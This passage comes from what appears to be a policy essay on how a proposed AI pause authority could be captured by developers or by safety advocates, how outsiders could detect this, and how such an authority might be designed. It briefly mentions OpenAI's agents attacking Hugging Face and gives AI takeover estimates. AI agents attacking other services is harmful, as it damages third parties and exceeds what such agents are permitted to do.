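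In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, so it was reasonable to ask whether he would read ambiguous results as alarming. The institute's published work gives little sign that he did. Its joint reports with the British institute described new models' abilities without calling for a halt. But the institute had no power to stop a model, so its record is weak evidence of how its staff would have used that power.

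### The attack on METR

In September 2026, days after four chief executives endorsed a slowdown, the Trump administration targeted effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that one of its under secretaries called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

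Curi reported that critics singled out individuals at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to AI companies. The White House officials in that article, however, objected to evaluators' closeness to the companies. An official with that concern should expect evaluators to miss dangers, which is the opposite of what critics of effective altruism fear.

METR takes no money from developers, and its list of donors doesn't include Coefficient Giving. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a large grant from a fund that pools money from many donors. But METR also thanks Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both prominent funders of work on catastrophic risk. Gyges traces another $10 million to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but can't prove it. METR is open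 about its outlook, and says in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI.

METR has published findings that someone campaigning for a halt would not have wanted, which suggests that it doesn't exaggerate danger. In 2025 it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. In 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low.

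### Can people with nothing to sell capture a regulator?

Safety advocates have interests even when they have no products to sell. A halt could bring a campaigner status, donations or a job at the authority, along with the satisfaction of stopping something dangerous. Someone who believes humanity's survival is at stake may also push harder than a lobbyist who is only doing a job.

Cultural capture doesn't require a commercial motive either. The legal scholar James Kwak wrote about it among financial regulators in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, but an authority's staff could be captured in the same way by safety researchers with whom they had shared a student society, a fellowship and an office building.

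In 2013 the US Chamber of Commerce accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of colluding with environmental groups that sued it for missing legal deadlines. The Chamber alleged that the agency settled these suits instead of defending itself, then issued the rules the groups wanted. It counted more than 60 such cases between 2009 and 2012, leading to over 100 rules. Congress's audit office then examined 32 major rules that the EPA issued between 2008 and 2013. Nine followed settlements of this kind, which set a deadline for the EPA's decision but did not dictate its content. The groups had more influence over the agency's priorities than over its conclusions. Influence over a pause authority's priorities could matter a great deal, because a group that got one developer's models reviewed first could cause a selective pause without changing any test.

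Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite saw public-interest groups mainly as a protection against capture. In "Tripartism" (1991), they argue that regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies that behave well, but that the repeated dealings between the same people that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. They therefore propose adding a public-interest group as a third party, which could see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations with the company, and prosecute the company if the regulator wouldn't. Under this arrangement, a developer that had won over the authority would still face scrutiny and possible prosecution by the group.

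They recognised that the guardian might fail too. A company could win it over, or it could be so zealous that it wanted to punish compliant companies, which would destroy the cooperation. They proposed letting rival groups compete for the position. For AI, this works only if the rivals differ, because replacing one group with another that has the same donor and the same view of AI would change little. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the harms of automated systems, would be a more useful rival because it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. Patients who hope that AI will find treatments would have a direct reason to challenge a halt that lasted too long.

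Since 1985, the Australian state of Victoria has let a non-commercial group, elected safety representatives, order their colleagues to stop work when there is an immediate threat to anyone's health. The representatives have to consult the employer first, and either side can call in a government inspector to settle the matter. An AI authority could likewise treat a request from safety advocates as a reason for a rapid independent review.

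### Fear of the visible mistake

Officials might order unwarranted pauses even without influence from advocates, because they may be criticised more for allowing harm than for delaying benefits. Medicines regulators face this imbalance. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and can sue, but many people who die waiting for a useful one never learn that it could have saved them. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he couldn't find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

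In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law more than halved the number of new drugs, and cost patients more in lost treatments than it saved them on useless ones. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though by less, so the law probably explains only part of the American decline.

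The same bias can be written as a rule for halting a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe unless the authority stops it, *L* the public's loss in that catastrophe, and *C* the cost of a halt. A halt benefits the public when the expected loss is greater than the cost:

*p* > *C* / *L*

Officials don't bear those losses themselves, but they do receive blame. If each dollar of catastrophe brings them *v* units of blame and each dollar of delay brings *d*, an official who only wants to avoid blame will order a halt when:

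*p* > (*d* / *v*) × (*C* / *L*)

Suppose a halt would cost $5 billion and a catastrophe $500 billion. The public would want a halt at any probability of catastrophe above 1%. If the official gets a tenth as much blame per dollar for delay as for catastrophe, the official will order a halt at any probability above 0.1%.

Real regulators are less uniformly cautious than this. The FDA's usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In a 2019 article, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting useful ones. They calculated that the best figure was about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and a little over 1% for prostate cancer. By their estimate, the usual standard was much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

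An AI authority's officials might also be blamed more for a halt than for inaction. Developers would publicise their losses from a halt, while the catastrophe it prevented would never appear in the news. The FDA became cautious after disasters, and the FAA acted much faster after the panel accident in 2024 than it had after the first 737 MAX crash. Officials would probably be too slow to order a halt before the first AI disaster and too quick afterwards. Safety advocates can make officials take the danger seriously sooner by publicising near-misses, but the same publicity after a disaster could prolong a halt that was no longer needed.

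### Richer opponents

One reply to the charge is that developers have far more money than the people who want to restrain them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have backed wealthy political action committees that accuse the safety movement of impeding American progress. One such committee, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, over four times Epoch AI's largest grant. In Becker's model of competing pressure groups, developers' spending would make it harder for advocates to win a wasteful policy.

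This reply is convincing for Congress, where legislators hear from both sides, but less so for a team of a hundred evaluators, who may rarely meet anyone with a different view. Developers can't easily use campaign donations to change how such a team interprets a test. They can offer its members jobs, but those offers would probably appeal least to the people who most fear AI.

Opposing pressures can also produce a bad compromise. Suppose advocates persuade the authority to set a very low pause threshold, and large developers persuade it to exempt companies with an approved internal safety programme. Both sides would gain something, but the pauses would mainly affect smaller developers that couldn't afford such a programme. As Laffont and Tirole warned, opposing groups don't necessarily cancel each other out.

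Removing the advocates could give developers more influence. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices needed their own technical experts partly so that corporate lobbying wouldn't overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Until Congress pays for those experts, officials who turn away fellows funded by philanthropists may have to rely on developers' engineers for technical explanations.

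### Advocates against Anthropic

A network whose members disagree about what to do is less likely to capture the authority. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

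Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and his philanthropy had been a major supporter of the Center for AI Safety, so the statement is good evidence that shared donors don't guarantee a shared position. But the centre may have had little funding left to lose, and a group that still depended on the money might have been more careful. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records the first of the three grants in the table, and Open Philanthropy described the last, in October 2023, as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations.

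The dispute is also mostly about whether to trust one company. Many of the safety researchers who signed would probably support a halt to self-improving AI, and they were complaining partly that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to stop. The statement is therefore stronger evidence against the theory that the safety movement works for Anthropic than against the fear that the movement would order too many pauses.

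Other disagreements concern pauses more directly. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, while Amodei supports a coordinated slowdown that would let training continue. Epoch AI says its staff are split on whether faster AI progress would be good for the world. In 2025 three of its researchers left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as quickly as possible. So people with the same funder can reach opposite conclusions about how fast AI should advance. An authority might still not hire from both sides, because people who think the danger is small seldom apply for jobs preventing it.

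People who agree that AI is dangerous can still write tests that suit some developers better than others. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that criticised the leading developers. The French company Mistral objected that the report's approach penalised open-weight models, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. An authority that adopted such a method could restrict open-weight developers more heavily without intending to favour anyone.

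### Too close to developers?

Many critics make the opposite charge, that safety organisations are too close to the AI companies to stop them. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded their inspectors.

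The links to Anthropic are the closest. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, and another major safety donor, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, also invested early. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, became a trustee of the body that helps choose that board. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works there. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and RAND called Matheny a financially disinterested trustee.

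Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from his investment would go to his philanthropic work. This removes the personal profit but not the whole conflict, because safety organisations could then depend on Anthropic's success for their grants. If a charity held $1 billion of Anthropic's shares and a halt cut the price by 10%, the charity would lose $100 million, enough for four grants as large as Epoch AI's in October. Epoch AI itself invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, so it could also lose money in a halt.

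Closeness to developers may already have made some funders less willing to support a pause. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, has written that many effective-altruist institutions don't want to fund public campaigns because doing so could reduce their influence inside the companies. If she is right, effective-altruist money has strengthened evaluation and research more than it has strengthened the campaign to stop AI.

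Sacks combined the two charges when he accused a "doomer industrial complex" of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. An evaluator can't wrongly halt a model and wrongly clear it in the same decision, but both charges can be true of the same evaluator, as the table shows for a test result that could reasonably go either way.

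| The evaluator's bias | Anthropic's model | A competitor's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A strong belief that AI is dangerous | Halt | Halt |
| Friendships with developers in general | Clear | Clear |
| A strong belief in danger, and trust in Anthropic alone | Clear | Halt |

The last combination would cause a selective pause. It resembles what researchers found among rating analysts, who could be accurate in general yet generous to a future employer. This could happen without anyone plotting it, since an evaluator who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may sincerely believe that the people they know at Anthropic will handle it better than strangers at Meta or xAI.

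So far, the public evidence gives little support to that combination. METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in several reviews, and the Center for AI Safety has attacked the company by name, but neither had to decide whether to halt the company. An authority could avoid favouritism by recruiting people with no links to any developer, but this might strengthen the shared belief in danger, because people who distrust every developer are the least likely to have worked for one.

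## How could outsiders tell that the authority had been captured?

Critics will cite a pause authority's decisions as evidence of capture, by developers when it clears a model and by safety advocates when it halts one.

### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss say in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone who alleges capture must meet three requirements. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards a particular group's. Because a motive or a benefit isn't enough, the accuser also needs evidence that the group intended the shift and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

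Suppose an authority must order a halt when AI doubles the pace of research. A month before a developer reaches that point, the authority raises the threshold to 2.5 times the normal pace, which clearly benefits the developer. To prove capture, an accuser would have to explain why the public needed the lower threshold, show that no new safety evidence justified the change, and trace the change to the developer's efforts. It would help to find an email in which the developer proposed the new figure before officials had considered it. Frequent references to the developer in the authority's published reasons would be much weaker evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

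Even what counts as the public interest is hard to agree on. The 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purpose Congress wrote into an agency's statute as the benchmark. That would work unless developers had already weakened the statute. The proposed Standards Authority would have no statute, so outsiders would have to judge it against a charter that three developers had written.

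Few accusations will meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major airline in 40 years, probably the closest American case to full proof, but even there they find evidence that the airlines' efforts caused its decisions hard to find. Such a high standard makes sense for abolishing an authority, but opening an investigation should require much less evidence.

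### Why a convenient decision proves little

Stigler recommended working out a regulation's real purpose from who gains and who loses. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* adds that a decision may match an industry's wishes because the public happens to want the same thing.

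Outsiders can mistake a decision that benefits an industry for evidence of capture. This seems to have happened with the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Scholars long treated the refusal as a classic case of capture because it protected existing stations from competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a re-examination that found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. They also discuss the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. The industry did influence the agency, but some of the pressure to favour drilling came from voters and from legislators who had given it conflicting aims.

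A regulator with no favourites can still treat large companies better. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) presents a mathematical model of drug approval in which no company has more political influence than another. Officials review test results as they arrive and decide when to approve the drug. Waiting gives them more information but annoys patients and manufacturers. They approve once the benefit exceeds both the expected damage to their reputation and the value of waiting longer. When a company has submitted many drugs before, officials are less uncertain about it and have less to learn from further tests, so they approve its next drug sooner. This can happen even if the company's safety record is worse than average.

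An AI authority might clear OpenAI's tenth model faster than a newcomer's first because it already knows OpenAI, without favouring the company. But Carpenter notes that political influence could add to the advantage of familiarity, so evidence that familiarity sped up a review doesn't rule out capture.

### Ten reviews without a halt

Pause decisions are harder to judge than drug approvals because there will be few of them, much of the evidence will be secret, and their results are often invisible. A halt that prevents a catastrophe can look the same as an unnecessary one, because no catastrophe follows in either case. Mistaken clearances are also hard to spot, because a dangerous model may happen to cause no harm.

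Outsiders may therefore fall back on counting halts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much they could learn. Suppose an honest authority would order a halt in 10% of its reviews and a captured one in 2%, and that an observer begins with a 30% suspicion of capture. The chance of ten reviews without a halt is 0.9^10, or about 35%, if the authority is honest, and 0.98^10, or about 82%, if it is captured. After ten such reviews, the observer's suspicion should be:

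(0.3 × 0.82) / (0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.35) ≈ 50%

The result depends heavily on how often halts are warranted. The table keeps the captured authority's rate at a fifth of the honest one's.

| Honest authority halts | Captured authority halts | Suspicion after ten reviews without a halt | Reviews without a halt before suspicion reaches 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% of reviews | 6% | 89% | 13 |
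| 10% | 2% | 50% | 45 |
| 5% | 1% | 39% | 92 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 32% | 472 |

If halts are warranted in only 1% of reviews, ten reviews without a halt are almost no evidence of capture. At 20 reviews a year, it would take more than 23 years to reach 95% confidence. People also disagree about how often halts are warranted. Someone who thinks frontier models are very dangerous will see ten reviews without a halt as strong evidence of capture, while someone who thinks they are mostly safe will think the regulator is doing its job. People who disagree about whether the authority has been captured may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

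The count is also easy to manipulate. A captured authority could halt one small developer with no political allies in Washington and look much more honest. With the rates in the original example, a single halt in ten reviews would lower the observer's suspicion from 30% to about 16%.

The same method applies to capture by safety advocates. Suppose an authority under their influence would order a halt in 30% of reviews, and an honest one in 10%. An observer who initially thought the chance of capture was 30% would raise it to about 67% after seeing three halts in ten reviews. But a run of unusually dangerous models would produce the same record.

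### Better signs, and the records needed to check them

Outsiders can learn more from how the authority reaches its decisions than from how many halts it orders. Carpenter observes in his ProMarket article that there are no agreed warning signs of capture. The five signs below are candidates, and each could indicate capture by developers or by safety advocates, depending on which group it favors.

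| Sign | What it could show | Records the authority would have to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders overrule evaluators, mostly in one direction | Pressure on the people who make the final decision | Each evaluator's recommendation and the leaders' written reasons, for halts and clearances alike |
| Thresholds change just before a model reaches them | A group fitting the rule to a result it expects | Dated drafts, the source of each change, and models' scores at the time |
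| Similar developers get different treatment | Favouritism that could lead to a selective pause | Test results, attempts allowed and time taken, for each developer |
| Redactions come without reasons | An effort to hide weak evidence or embarrassing conduct | Who requested each redaction, why, and whether it affects a conclusion |
| Forecasts keep failing in one direction | A shared bias, or dependence on one group's information | Dated numerical forecasts, their methods and the later results |

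To prove that a group had caused the problem, outsiders would need, besides these signs, a log of the authority's meetings and correspondence with developers, safety groups and politicians.

#### Overruled staff

The FDA shows what such records can reveal. It must publish its reviewers' scientific assessments thirty days after it approves a new drug. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) read the files on all 174 new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. They found disagreement in 24% of the files, and disagreement about whether to approve the drug in 7%. Leaders of a healthy agency will therefore sometimes overrule their staff, especially on difficult questions.

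When FDA officials disagreed over approving a drug, medical reviewers and statisticians opposed approval in eight of the ten cases that involved them, while division and office directors opposed it in only one of 14. The files cover only drugs that the FDA approved, so they leave out any case in which a director rejected a drug that the reviewers supported. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that leaders sided with industry. A pause authority that published its reasoning only when it ordered a halt would create the opposite distortion, because outsiders would never see the cases in which evaluators recommended a halt and were overruled.

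The format of the records matters too. When the FDA was replacing its separate reviews with a single integrated one, MacGregor and colleagues warned that the new format might no longer show who had disagreed. No law would require a private Standards Authority to publish any records, so it could withhold them all.

#### Ignored advisers

Outsiders could also compare the authority's decisions with the advice of outside experts. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of its advisers' votes from 2010 to 2021. In 20 of the 25 disagreements about new drugs, the FDA approved a drug that its advisers had voted against.

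One year after the votes, the FDA had approved 85% of the drugs its advisers supported and declined to approve 88% of those they opposed, so it showed no clear lean either way. Many of the later approvals came years after the vote, when manufacturers might have produced new evidence. An auditor who compared only the votes with the final decisions could mistake a response to better data for a favour. However, an authority can also avoid overruling its advisers by not consulting them. The FDA rarely asked its advisers to look at the new data, and it held 18 advisory meetings in 2021, down from 50 in 2012.

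A captured authority could also choose advisers who were likely to agree with it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings at which about half the people were temporary members. The FDA's decisions matched the temporary members' recommendations 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' 80.7% of the time, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Because the votes were public, researchers could check for this kind of selection without relying on the agency's word.

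#### Shifting thresholds and unequal treatment

Thresholds for AI need frequent revision, so an authority will sometimes, by coincidence, change one shortly before a model reaches it. If it revises a threshold every four months, about one model in four will reach the threshold in the month after a revision. The direction of the revisions is better evidence of capture than their timing. If honest revisions are as likely to raise a threshold as to lower it, the chance that four in a row would raise it is one in 16, which is low enough to justify asking who proposed them.

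Unequal treatment is easiest to detect when two regulators judge the same company, as federal and state examiners do for many American banks. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* notes that the best-known study of these examiners had to leave out 1,333 nationally chartered banks because only one agency examines them. A single pause authority's decisions would likewise have no second regulator's judgments to be compared with. Researchers could compare how it treated different developers, but differences between the developers' models could also explain differences in treatment.

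Even clear evidence of unequal treatment does not establish its cause. The 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal and colleagues, reported that capture by industry could explain some of the difference between federal and state examiners. By April 2013, a revised version found no support for corruption as a cause. Specialists with years of ratings changed their explanation, so outsiders with only a handful of AI reviews should be cautious about explaining them.

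#### Redactions and forecasts

A redaction may protect a trade secret, as Anthropic said the redactions in METR's November assessment did, but readers can't check this without seeing the redacted text. An inspector with access to the secret material could check a random sample of redactions. If a tenth of all redactions were unjustified, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of them (1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%). The inspector could publish the proportion found to be unjustified without revealing any secrets.

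Forecasts are easier to check, provided the authority records them before it knows the answer. If it is as likely to guess too high as too low, the chance that at least nine of ten forecasts would underestimate AI progress is about 1%. But that calculation assumes the errors are independent, and one surprising advance can make every forecast for the year too low. Outsiders should therefore compare the authority's errors with those in forecasts that independent forecasters made on the same date. If the authority persistently underestimated progress by more than they did, which would favour developers, that would be stronger grounds for suspicion than the errors alone.

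### Adding up the signs

Several weak signs can together justify strong suspicion. If three independent signs are each twice as likely in a captured authority as in an honest one, seeing all three raises a 30% suspicion to about 77%. If one incompetent director caused all three, they should count as roughly one sign, and suspicion rises only to about 46%.

Someone also has to assess the combined evidence of capture. Carpenter doubts that courts are well suited to this. He prefers inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government agencies, because they can investigate how influence worked, but he worries that they are too busy. He is also wary of academics, whose universities increasingly depend on corporate and government money. In AI, the experts best able to judge the authority may have worked for a developer or received a grant from a safety donor.

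Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies' complaints about capture, which seem to serve the companies' own purposes. A developer facing a halt has an obvious reason to say that safety advocates have taken over the authority. The claim might still be true, and outsiders can test it without trusting the developer if the evaluators' recommendations and meeting logs are public.

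## Can the authority be designed to resist capture?

By the time outsiders can prove capture, the authority may already have blocked several warranted pauses. Congress could close some channels of influence in advance with a compulsory levy, narrow cooling-off rules and a legal right of access to models. Other choices, such as who can order a halt and what happens if they can't agree, affect the whole authority. Most of these choices protect against one kind of capture but make another easier.

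### Automatic triggers

A statute could require a halt whenever a model passed a threshold, so that no official would have to decide. A developer would then gain nothing by pressing the head of the authority for another month of experiments.

American bank regulators have worked under a similar rule since the early 1990s. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let insolvent lenders stay open and lose more money, partly under pressure from politicians. Congress responded by tying regulators' actions to a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses. When capital falls to 2% of assets, regulators generally must take over the bank within 90 days or justify another course.

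The rule limited regulators' discretion but applied too late. In 2011 Congress's audit office examined the banks that had fallen short of the rule's capital requirements since 2008 and then failed. Every one of those failures cost the deposit insurance fund money. Capital is a late sign of trouble because a bank's loans can go bad well before its accounts show the losses. An AI trigger would have the same weakness if it relied on a measure that rose late or that the developer itself calculated.

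Automatic triggers also move the pressure to whoever writes the threshold. That can be an improvement, because legislators can set the threshold before anyone knows whose model will reach it first. But with only half a dozen frontier developers, each can make a good guess at whose it will be, and every revision reopens the argument over where to set the threshold. Discretion lets officials respond to dangers that nobody thought to write into a rule. A threshold based on test scores might not have covered OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

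As a compromise, the trigger could start a short halt, and officials could then decide whether to extend it. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of safe models and the authority reviewed 20 models a year, it would order about one needless halt a year. If a halt cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue while it lasted, as in the earlier example, ten days would cost it about $180 million. But nobody could block a pause just by delaying the decision. Ending the halt early could require a supermajority and signed reasons, so a developer would have to persuade several people, who would then have to defend the decision in public.

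### When the evidence is unclear

Suppose evaluators can show that 70% of the models they review are safe and 2% are dangerous. The outcome for the other 28%, or five to six models a year, depends on which side has to prove its case.

If a developer must prove safety before development can continue, it has a reason to produce evidence quickly, because missing files and disputed tests prolong its own halt. It would benefit from those delays if development could continue until the authority proved danger. Requiring proof of safety means a developer can't gain by providing no evidence, though it could still hide a bad result among good ones.

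Halting by default gives the same advantage to safety advocates, who would only have to keep raising doubts. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause a catastrophe, so the outcome would depend heavily on the standard of proof. Nguyen and colleagues think an oversight body should admit that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. If the law demanded more confidence than that, a halt could become indefinite without anyone having decided that it should.

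Congress could apply the stricter default only to models far more capable than any the authority had cleared, and let other work continue unless the authority objected. Developers would argue that their new models were only slightly better than their old ones, but evaluators could test that claim more easily than a general claim that a model was safe.

### More than one body with the power to halt

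Suppose that either of two bodies can order a pause, and that developers have a 30% chance of capturing each. If the risks are independent, developers have a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of capturing both, which they would need to do to block every warranted pause. But a second body also makes unwarranted pauses more likely. If each body has a 10% chance of ordering one, and these errors are also independent, the chance that at least one does is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Other voting rules would strike a different balance between blocked and unwarranted pauses.

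| Who must agree to a halt | Chance that capture blocks a warranted pause | Chance of an unwarranted pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One body acting alone | 30% | 10% |
| Either of two bodies | 9% | 19% |
| Both of two bodies | 51% | 1% |
| Any two of three bodies | 22% | 3% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree is better than relying on a single body on both counts. However, it requires three teams of evaluators, and the field barely has enough people for one.

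The two bodies would probably hire from the same small group of people, which would weaken the protection. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers win over this shared pool of staff and so capture both bodies. Otherwise, they have an independent 12.5% chance of capturing each one. The overall risk for each body is still 30%, but the chance that developers capture both rises from 9% to about 21%. The two bodies would also be more likely to make the same mistakes, so the chance of an unwarranted pause would fall somewhat below 19%.

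Sharing a superior has the same effect as sharing staff. If Congress passed both the SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, the Commerce and Homeland Security departments would each have emergency powers, but both secretaries would serve the same president. A state regulator would be more independent of Washington. None of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could in principle provide the second body. Courts might object, though, if one state stopped work that mattered to the whole country.

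### Dividing the work

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the authority by function. One body would define what counts as safe and would take no industry money. An engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which runs shared AI benchmarks, would maintain the testing tools, which developers could pay for. Other institutions would run the evaluations. They suggest, for example, pairing RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

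They would also write each developer's funding and model access into the same multiyear agreement, so that the developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. They want rules on classified findings in place before there are any, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. Such rules would make it harder to use national security as an excuse for hiding an embarrassing result.

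The main difficulty is finding neutral funding. Apart from industry, the most likely sources are Congress and the foundations that already fund much of AI safety, so excluding developers' money could increase the influence of politicians or safety donors. RAND itself has received millions from Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy. If three institutions share the work and none orders a halt, each can blame the others unless the law gives one the final decision.

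### Private regulators under licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark, proposes that private organisations do the regulating. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, license several private regulators, and require every developer to buy the services of one. Developers could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but in theory they couldn't shop for a lenient one, because a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope this market would attract the engineers and investment that government agencies can't.

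The proposal applies this idea to biological weapons. A government expert group would license a testing company only if its work justified high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists or other non-state groups make such weapons. The group would decide what counted as "high confidence" and re-examine the companies as testing methods improved.

The scheme depends on the government being able to measure results. It can judge a private regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but a private regulator of frontier models could be far too lax for years before a catastrophe revealed it. Until then, regulators would compete mainly on price and convenience, which favours lax review. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that private regulators might help their customers cheat, and cite the credit rating agencies and Boeing as examples of what happens when governments neglect oversight.

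They also acknowledge that a market with only two or three developers may be too small to support competing regulators. A small market would also remove another advantage they claim for the scheme, that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. Without the scheme, the government would need to supervise only about half a dozen frontier developers.

Ball adapted this idea into a voluntary scheme. A developer that met a private body's standards and passed its yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. A government commission would license the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, even if it had done nothing wrong.

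This penalty is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body. Suppose four developers use the same body, and each has a 5% chance a year of an accident serious enough for the body to lose its licence. Each developer would have a 19% chance of losing its protection that year (1 − 0.95^4), compared with 5% if it were the body's only client. Ball also suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in developers, barring recent industry employees from the private bodies' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from industry.

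However, the more developers a body certifies, the more damage the commission would do by revoking its licence, and the less likely the commission would be to act. American prosecutors faced this problem after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving four large firms to audit most big companies. In 2005 they charged one of the four, KPMG, with conspiracy over illegal tax shelters. A conviction might have left only three firms, and the prosecutors agreed to suspend the case, then dropped it once KPMG had met their terms.

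Ball's incentive is also weak where a pause matters most. The protection wouldn't cover harm from a developer's internal use of its models, so certification would offer little in return for slowing automated research. A developer facing a halt could leave the scheme and accept the risk of lawsuits.

### A board like the one that writes accounting rules

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) proposes that an independent board write standards for frontier developers and that auditors check whether each developer follows them. He wants to keep both industry and the White House at a distance. His model is international accounting. In 1973, accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write common standards, and for decades it operated as a club. It changed because the SEC refused to recognise its rules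 until it did so.

In 2001 the accounting board's members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. Governments and large customers could use the same leverage on the planned Standards Authority by refusing to recognise its certificates until its founders gave up control.

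Even this much independence gave way under pressure. In October 2008, when European governments demanded relief for their banks, the accounting board skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses. An AI board would face at least as much pressure when one of its standards would stop a leading developer. It would also be unable to order the halt itself. An official with legal power would have to do that, and in the United States that official would probably answer to the president.

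### The president's control

Until recently, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The law allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump had dismissed two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. The Court held that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf.

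The ruling directly covered only one agency, but the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, as it would by ordering a company to stop training a model. In a separate case on the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history, which a new AI authority would lack. Even with party balance and staggered terms, ControlAI's commissioners could therefore lose their jobs the first time they displeased the president.

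The democratic argument for this control is that voters can punish a president for a bad decision but can't vote out a commissioner. The Court also reasoned that officials free of the president often become more dependent on Congress, where developers lobby heavily. But voters can judge only the decisions they hear about, and they may never learn of a halt that the White House blocked before anyone announced it.

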